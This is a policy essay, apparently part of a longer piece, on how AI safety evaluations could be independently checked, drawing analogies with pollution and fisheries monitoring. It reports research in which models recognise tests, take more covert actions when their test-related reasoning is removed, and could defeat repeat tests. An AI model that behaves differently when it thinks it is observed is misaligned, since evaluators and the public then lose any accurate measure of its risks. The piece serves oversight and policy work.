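Developers do have a reason to test thoroughly, because they want to know what their product can do. They also understand its quirks better than anyone. But their motive is probably weaker for an ability that no legitimate customer would pay for, such as evading the company's own monitoring.

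OpenAI recommends that reports state the budget and harness, and that evaluators call a score a lower bound if performance was still improving when they stopped. This would let an expert reader see weak effort, but it wouldn't make anyone try harder.

### The model may recognize the test

Fishing crews in New England made shorter trips when an observer was aboard. AI models can also behave differently when they are observed, and this is harder to correct for because the model being tested is the one reacting.

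Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose if it was led to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove the ability being tested or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version of the test without the threat. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model was honest or behaved well because it suspected a test.

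Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, done with OpenAI on an older model, o3. Researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. Removing passages in which it speculated about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test, with the passages left in, would thus have found little more than half the covert actions that appeared without them. The exact figures may not carry over to normal use because edited reasoning is artificial, but both changes were in the expected direction.

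Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it has recognized a test. When Anthropic examined the internal signals of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs that the model had recognized a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases. The model's written output mentioned a possible test in only 0.8%.

Even an honest in-house evaluator could get safer-looking answers from a model than the public would. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Models answered more cautiously when the person asking seemed to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, though, and staff can pose as ordinary users.

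A backcheck doesn't solve this, because a model that detects the first test will probably detect the repeat. Two evaluators who don't know each other could then get the same wrong number. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

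Developers can also dampen the internal signals linked to a model recognising that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with two models, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. The technique requires "white-box" access, the ability to see and alter a model's internals, so at present it favours in-house testing.

The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. He also said it is very difficult to know how far results apply outside the test settings.

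### Six conditions for borrowing the model

Self-monitoring works best when six conditions hold. Even smoke readings by a plant's own staff don't meet all of them.

| Condition | Smoke readings by plant staff | AI safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| A settled method | Yes | No |
| A skill that can be examined | Yes, against a meter | Partly |
| A repeatable measurement | No, because the plume is gone | Yes with the same model and settings, but settings change the score |
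| A cheap independent recheck | Only of a later plume | Affordable, but short of people, time and access |
| A penalty for false reports | Yes, including prison | Small fines in US states, larger ones in the EU |
| A measurer the firm cannot replace | No | No |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, judged the science of evaluation too immature to certify that a system is safe. That still seems right. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Fixed tests are useful for comparing models but less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a determined attacker won't keep to the fixed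 conditions.

An examiner could test evaluators' skill by training a model with a hidden ability and seeing whether a candidate can bring it out. The examiner would know the right answer, as instructors at smoke school do from a meter reading. The exam could weed out poor evaluators, but it would cover only tricks the examiner had thought of and would probably need frequent revision. California has begun with outside evaluators instead of company staff. In September 2026 it enacted one law on standards for the organizations that would employ them and another to create a public registry, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

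AI safety tests are easier to repeat than wastewater tests. A company can save the exact model and every word of a test so that someone else can run it again a year later, whereas a wastewater regulator cannot sample last year's discharge again. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the repeat has to include enough attempts to average out chance. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small differences in wording can also change the outcome, and that sharing every detail of the original test may expose company secrets.

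Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a moderately thorough outside audit would cost $1 million or more. Money is therefore a much smaller obstacle to rechecking a large developer's results than it was for the plants in Gujarat. The main obstacles are the shortage of evaluators and the developer's control over what they see and for how long.

The fines differ greatly between California and the EU, but violations are hard to prove under any law because an evaluator who made ten attempts instead of 200 hasn't made a false statement.

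A developer can dismiss an in-house evaluator or stop inviting an outside one. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that outside evaluators feel they must be careful if they want developers to invite them back. Employees may feel the same pressure. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about talking to outsiders.

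Certified in-house evaluators relying on their own submitted data would therefore fail the conditions on method and replacement, and do poorly on the penalty. Certification improves only the second condition. The third offers the best opportunity for improvement, since a regulator could require developers to keep everything needed to repeat a test.

### Who would choose and pay the evaluator?

Most current proposals keep the developer's own tests and add outside evaluators. They differ in how much access those evaluators get, and several don't specify who hires them.

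Brundage and colleagues set out four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months, mostly querying one system | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months, some access to internals, company records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
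| 3 | Several years, with access to all models and relevant decisions | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, its contributors considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An internal audit department does not count as independent at any level, so certified staff could not replace outside auditors. Many of the contributors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the answer, but they openly acknowledge that the first two levels can prove little against a company that sets out to deceive.

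Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest is black-box access with little background information, for minor updates. The middle level adds limited views of the model's internals, for larger jumps in ability. The highest gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. Deeper access should help evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss and reduce false alarms.

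Apollo Research goes further and wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used in their tests, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. Apollo would benefit commercially or professionally from this rule, but the evidence on test recognition supports it.

The Frontier Model Forum gives developers the most discretion. In its view, outside assessments complement internal ones, and developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It also suggests that internal staff could conduct open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. This comes close to certified in-house evaluators, except that the Forum doesn't explain what would protect these staff from management.

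| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Usually the developer, under standard terms meant to stop it from shopping for a lenient auditor | The developer or donors at first, and someone other than the developer from level 3 |
| AI Security Institute | The government, as the evaluator, though it needs the developer's cooperation before release | Taxpayers |
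| Frontier Model Forum | The developer | Undecided |
| The access levels, Apollo Research's parity rule and OpenAI's playbook | Left open | Left open |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic for now, except where evaluators have their own funding |

The last row is a hybrid in which outsiders work inside the company. Amodei proposed it in September 2026, and six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced Accenture as the first partner. Accenture's staff will have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and question the people who build it.

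This solves much of the access problem, but the evaluators are only partly independent in other respects. Anthropic selected Accenture and pays it. Evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), and the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors work for the regulator, and the bank can't dismiss them.

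Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, NPR reported. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators do no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. By that standard Accenture looks like a poor choice, even if its staff do excellent work. The case of China's air monitoring stations shows that a side contract can buy considerable influence.

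Daily contact with a firm's staff brings a subtler risk, that evaluators will come to share the firm's outlook. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article. Chiodo made the same complaint, but he also argued that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to give evaluators that access without some capture, though rotating them might help.

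Anthropic itself says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Brundage and colleagues list further options, including insurers, who would lose money if they underestimated a risk, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. Gujarat is one of the few places where anyone has tested an alternative.

### An illustrative design

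The following design is only an illustration. It joins parts that regulators have used elsewhere, and nobody has tried the combination on AI.

1. **Certified staff evaluators** run the developer's tests, including those during training. They retake a practical exam every six months. They can contact the regulator without a manager's permission, and the law protects their pay and promotion as well as their jobs.
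2. **Preserved test records** begin before each test. The developer registers the question, the method, the budget and the result that would cause concern. It then keeps the exact model, the settings and the full output of every run, including those it would rather forget.
3. **Assigned outside evaluators** examine each major model. An administrator chooses them from a list of qualified organizations and pays them from a levy on developers. They get the same access as the developer's staff and may not do other business with the company.
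4. **Random repeat tests** cover 10% of the registered tests. The administrator picks them only after the developer has submitted its results. Outside evaluators also repeat every test that could decide whether the model crosses a danger threshold.

Suppose a developer registers 200 tests for a new model and falsifies five of the results. If the outsiders repeat 20 tests at random, they have about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. A random draw would probably miss a single false result, so the outsiders need to repeat the decisive tests every time.

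A repeat test also needs enough tasks to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the developer reports that its model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and the repeat finds 45. If the two runs are independent, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 7 points, so a gap of 15 is a little over twice that. It would justify a close look at the records, but not an accusation. If the repeat found 35, the gap would be small enough to put down to chance.

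The design should be good at catching invented scores, missing runs and test formats chosen after the results were known. The assigned evaluators can use their own methods as well as repeat the developer's, so they could also expose weak elicitation. The administrator chooses the next evaluator, so evaluators wouldn't lose future work by writing a critical report.

It would miss several things:

- A model that recognizes both the original test and the repeat could pass twice. Access to the model's internals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.
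- Staff could try a test informally, see a bad result and never register it. At Hamaoka, the rejected simulations existed for years without the regulator's knowledge. Computer logs and insiders might reveal such practice runs, but a random repeat wouldn't.
- Neither the staff nor the outsiders would find a danger that nobody had thought to test for, or a model that the developer had hidden from them.
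- Evaluators might do only what the rules require. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists mainly to satisfy a law.

The cost estimate is based on the assumption that five developers each release three major models a year. The $1 million audit figure comes from Brundage and colleagues, and the other amounts are assumptions.

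| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned outside evaluation | 15 models at $1 million | $15 million |
| Repeat tests | 20 random and 10 decisive tests per model, at $10,000 each | $4.5 million |
| Exams, assignments and record checks | Lump sum | $5 million |
| Total | | $24.5 million |

If the five companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, the levy would be about 0.025% of revenue. The observer fee for fishing vessels off Alaska was 1.25% of the value of their catch, about 50 times that rate. These figures leave out the cost of the developers' own staff and storage. Thorough audits could easily cost several times the assumed amount, but the levy would still be small.

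Finding the evaluators would be harder. If each model needed a team of eight for three months, the 15 evaluations would occupy 30 people full time for a year, from a field of a few hundred who also have other work. Random assignment would make little difference in a speciality such as biological weapons if only two or three organizations were qualified.

Delay could be the largest cost. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, so if a new model would earn an extra $10 million a day, the wait would cost its developer about $280 million, more than 11 times the yearly budget for the whole scheme. Developers would therefore press hard for shorter tests, as SecureBio's four days suggest they already do. The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version that closely resembles the final model. That would leave less to check just before release, but someone would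 have to verify that the two versions were similar enough, and the institute described the definition of "similar" as an open scientific question.
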